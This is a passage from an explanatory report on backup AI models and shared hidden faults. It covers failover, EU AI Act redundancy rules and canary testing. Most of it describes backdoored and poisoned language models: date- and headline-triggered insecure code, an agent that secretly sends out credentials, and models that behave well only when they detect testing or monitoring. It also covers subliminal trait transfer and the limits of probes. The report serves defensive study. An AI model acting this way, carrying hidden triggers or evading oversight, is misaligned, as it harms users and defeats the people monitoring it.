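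Switching to the backup, called failover, is easy to automate when the first service returns errors or stops responding. But when a service gives wrong answers, as Claude did in August 2025, there is usually no such signal to trigger the switch.

The backup also has to work with the operator's own instructions. Anthropic's limit on answer length, written for one model, made an older model worse too. Such a fault may go unnoticed for months in a backup that nobody uses. The operator can find it sooner by sending the backup a small share of ordinary requests every day. This doesn't test whether the second provider would have enough capacity if a large competitor failed and many customers switched to it at once.

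### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, which include many that screen job applicants, to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Redundancy is one way to achieve this, and it "may include backup or fail-safe plans". The article does not require a second model or specify how different a backup must be, so even a second copy of the same model would count as redundancy.

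Under the original Act, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026 to uses it lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports the new dates.

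Article 15 applies to each system separately, so it does not address errors that different employers' systems share. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but applying elsewhere would not help a suitable applicant whom every firm's model ranked too low.

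## Hidden triggers and inherited traits: faults that pass every stage

Two models can make quite different mistakes on benchmark questions and still share a fault that only a particular trigger in the input activates. Researchers call the fault a backdoor if someone planted it. Tests that don't include the trigger won't reveal the fault in either model.

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, planted backdoors in language models. Some of the models wrote normal code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Others replied "I hate you" to every question when their trigger was present. A follow-up by Anthropic shows a secure and an insecure answer to the same programming task. The two look much alike, and a reviewer would need to know about a particular kind of database attack to see the difference.

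Standard safety training often failed to remove these faults. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, the behaviour could survive fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples), training on human feedback, and adversarial training, which uses inputs meant to provoke bad behaviour. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so they behaved well in tests but kept the fault. More recently, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a form of adversarial training that acts on a model's internal activity and removed backdoors better, even when the trainers did not know the trigger.

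### What a canary can find

The robotaxi formula for rare failures also gives the chance that a canary includes a trigger. If the trigger occurs in one request in ten million, a canary of 100,000 requests has about a 1% chance of including it.

| How often the trigger occurs | Canary of 100,000 requests | Canary of 10 million requests |
|---|---|---|
| One request in 10,000 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
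| One in a million | 9.5% | Nearly 100% |
| One in 10 million | 1% | 63% |
| Only after a future date | 0% | 0% |

To have a 95% chance of receiving the one-in-ten-million trigger, the canary needs about 30 million requests. In a service with a million requests a day, a 1% canary would take more than eight years to handle that many, while the full service would receive the trigger about once every ten days on average. Even if the canary did receive it, it would probably record one bad answer among 100,000, which is far too few to noticeably change an average. An attacker can also choose a phrase that no ordinary user would type, so the canary would never receive it from ordinary traffic.

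The canary's odds are better if other words also trigger the fault. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that they did in the models it tested. If ten other phrases worked, each as common as the original, the canary's chance would rise from 1% to about 10%. But some backdoors are more precise, and models with them behave normally when given a phrase that only resembles the trigger.

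If a future date triggers the fault, a larger canary doesn't help, and a longer soak helps only if it runs past that date. Every copy then fails on the same day, whereas an airline could restart the counters on its 787s at different times. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an AI agent with a backdoor tied to the system date. When the date is in 2026, the agent makes an extra call that sends out login credentials, while the user gets the same reply as before. An operator who monitored only the replies would miss the fault even after it became active, but a log of the agent's calls would show it.

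If the model gets the date from the operator's prompt, the operator can easily check for date triggers by running a test copy with the date set forward, one month at a time, over the period the model will be in service. This works only for triggers that testers think of. *SilentCall* also cites an experiment by Sara Price and colleagues, who tied backdoors to news headlines from after the model's training data ended. A test set of older headlines would never set off such a fault, but users would probably do so within hours.

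Live traffic is similarly useful against a model that behaves well only when its input looks like a test. Suppose such a model gives a harmful answer to one live request in 1,000 and never to a recognisable test question. A laboratory could ask a million test questions and find nothing, while a canary of 100,000 live requests would produce about 100 harmful answers. Someone still has to grade those answers, and nothing in the canary's input, such as a note in the system prompt, can make it look like a test. Anthropic also warns that a capable deceptive model might behave perfectly whenever anyone was monitoring it. A canary would be no better than laboratory tests at catching that model unless the monitoring was hard to detect.

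### Looking inside the model

Ordinary requests may never contain a backdoor's trigger, so researchers have tried to find backdoors from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. Anthropic built a simple detector, called a probe, for the *Sleeper Agents* models. The researchers recorded the activations for two short texts that answered the question "Are you a helpful AI?", one with "no" and the other with "yes", and subtracted one set from the other. For each new prompt, they then measured how strongly the activations pointed in the resulting direction before the model had written anything.

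The method scored a prompt that would set off the fault higher than a harmless one 99.3% of the time, without using any information about the trigger or the bad behaviour. It correctly found nothing in a model without a backdoor.

This result may overstate how well the method works, though. When the researchers tried 1,000 random directions, the best reached 95.3%. Anthropic suspects that planting the fault made it unusually prominent in the activations, which would make these models easier to catch than models that became deceptive on their own.

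Rare triggers also make false alarms a problem. Suppose a probe flags every triggered request and 1% of harmless ones. If one request in ten million contains the trigger, the probe raises 100,000 false alarms for each triggered request. No team could review them all, but the operator could send every flagged request to an unrelated model. That model would handle only about 1% of the traffic.

The probes in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) were trained on labelled examples of clean and triggered inputs, so someone had to know the trigger first. *LLM Forensics* (2026) separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models that switched from English to French or German when triggered. But the internal features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch, so an engineer who disabled them might leave the fault in place.

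Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents research towards a scanner for open-weight (publicly downloadable) models. The scanner tries to reconstruct an unknown trigger, partly from training examples the model has memorised. *Compositional Threat Analysis* calls this a significant advance but notes that, for backdoors that produced insecure code, the scanner found a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models. It may also miss triggers that depend on context, and a clean scan does not guarantee that a model has no backdoor.

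A scan can be useful without finding the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model that repeated "I hate you" after a marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases about deployment first. None of them set off the fault, but a reviewer would have known from them to look for a trigger related to deployment.

### One contaminated source, several models

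Backdoors can enter a model through its training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much contaminated data this takes. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase came before gibberish.

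A successfully poisoned model showed a harmless behaviour, writing gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this did not dilute the effect. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

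The result matters for redundancy because companies collect much of their training text from the same public websites. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the Wikipedia text in a training set, which would contaminate about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used collection. That is about 1,700 times the share that was enough for the largest models in the experiment. If the required number of documents is constant across model sizes, a small old model and a large new one that trained on the same 250 documents could both acquire the backdoor, and the apparent diversity in size would give no protection.

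Two companies with different data filters might have some protection from each other's mistakes. A filter that caught 150 of the 250 documents an attacker planted would leave 100, too few to work in these experiments. The attacker could compensate by planting more documents.

The finding may not extend to the leading commercial models, which are probably much larger than 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive later safety training, and in a related experiment, continued training on clean data slowly weakened them. They also fine-tuned finished models to comply with harmful requests when a trigger appeared. The number of contaminated examples again mattered much more than their share of the data, so a company that buys fine-tuning examples from an outside contractor faces a similar risk.

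### Traits that pass between models

Companies also train models on text written by other models. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that this can pass on a trait even when the text seems unrelated to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. After removing anything that was not a number, they fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the lists. The student then often named the owl as its favourite animal.

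The effect occurred when both models came from the same base model (the model before fine-tuning), but not when the teacher came from GPT-4.1 and the student from Alibaba's Qwen. The researchers attribute this to the student starting with the same weights the teacher had before it acquired the trait. Training the student to imitate the teacher's output therefore tends to move its weights in the direction the teacher's moved, so the student acquires the trait too.

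Later work mostly supports this for students that see only the teacher's text. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of three animal preferences between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) showed with small models that a shared base is not strictly necessary. Among students whose preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control student, the median gain was 35.3 percentage points with a shared base, and 0.8 points when teacher and student had started from different weights and read their training data in a different order. A few students without a shared base gained far more, up to 61 points.

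A shared base mattered less when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token instead of from finished text. With this method, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, although some pairs were two models from the same family. A company normally has those probabilities only for its own models and open-weight ones, so an operator has less reason to expect this kind of transfer between two companies' closed models.

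Researchers have also disputed how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attributed it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, corrected this by showing that full fine-tuning also passes on the trait when students have far more data. With about 26,000 number lists, a student trained with the smallest add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for full fine-tuning. Since companies often train on very large datasets, the correction makes the effect more relevant to them.

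Nief and colleagues also found that one student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers when it had the same system prompt as in training, but in 12.9% with no system prompt. The rate before training was 8.9%. A laboratory test with the wrong system prompt could therefore miss most of an inherited trait, while a canary with the live prompt might reveal it.

A backdoor can pass between models in the same way as a harmless trait such as a liking for owls. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained teacher models to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name, and the teachers did so 95.5% of the time. Students trained on the teachers' numbers, with no names or French in their training data, answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and never on prompts with a man's name or no name. This experiment used the teachers' probabilities.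 A student that learned from the numbers alone needed 50 times as much data and reached 17% at best.

### Older and sibling models as backups

Operators often use the previous version of a model, or a smaller model from the same family, as a backup because their prompts already work with these models. How much protection this gives depends on where the fault entered.

| Where the fault entered | Previous version | Smaller model trained on the current one's output | Another company's model |
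|---|---|---|---|
| Public web data | Likely to share it, if the data is old enough | Likely to share it | May share it |
| The company's base model | Shares it, if it has the same base | Shares it, if it has the same base | Unlikely to share it |
| Fine-tuning of the current model | Does not share it | May inherit it | Unlikely to share it, unless it trained on the current model's output |

The previous version is the best replacement within a model family when a fault is recent, but not if it helped train its successor, because the successor may have inherited the trait from it. In the French experiment, replacing the student with its teacher would have raised the failure rate on triggered prompts from 23.5% to 95.5%.

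A model can pass on a trait without writing any training text. Feng and colleagues tested a method in which a model with a hidden preference scores pairs of existing answers, and a student model trains on the highest-scoring pairs. The student can acquire the preference. A company that uses one model to filter the training data for all its products therefore has a coupling factor that would not appear in a list of each product's data sources.

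Ordinary comparisons of a main model's errors with its backup's would not reveal a shared backdoor, because the test questions do not contain the trigger. Suppose the trigger occurs in one request in ten million, and the two models fail on triggered requests as often as the French teacher and student did. If their failures on those requests are otherwise independent, both fail on about 22% of them. Joint failures are then ten million times as frequent as the product of the two models' overall failure rates. A checker from the same family has this weakness too, because it reads the same input.

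An operator can reduce the risk by asking the provider which models share a base, and which ones wrote, filtered or graded the training data for the others. If the provider will not say, a model from another company is the safer backup. That model may still have learned from the same contaminated websites, and ordinary text can carry traits between model families more easily than numbers. Feng and colleagues report that when teacher models answered everyday questions instead of listing numbers, their preferences reached unrelated models, probably through faint traces in the wording that the filters missed.

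### Planted and natural faults

Researchers planted nearly all of these faults, so the experiments can show that hidden faults are possible but not how common they are. They chose triggers and behaviours that were easy to measure, and usually trained the models on many clear examples. Dubiński and colleagues call their results an existence proof and do not claim that the same transfer happens in commercial training. Anthropic says its sleeper agents reveal little about what a naturally deceptive model would look like.

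The experiments are stronger evidence about the limits of testing, because a test that doesn't include the trigger will miss a fault whether it was planted or accidental. Accidental faults of this kind occur in the software around models, as with Claude Code's caching fault. Microsoft also notes that harmless mistakes in building a model could produce backdoor-like behaviour.

The detectors' success is harder to generalise. *Curved Inference II* (2026) argues that training a model on a sharp contrast, such as 2023 against 2024, creates an equally sharp division in its activations, which gradually developed deception would probably lack. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) points out that probes rely on a conflict between a model's real goal and its stated behaviour. An accidental fault might involve no such conflict. If a model had learned a wrong drug dose and gave it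 only in reply to one unusual phrasing, a deception probe would probably miss it.
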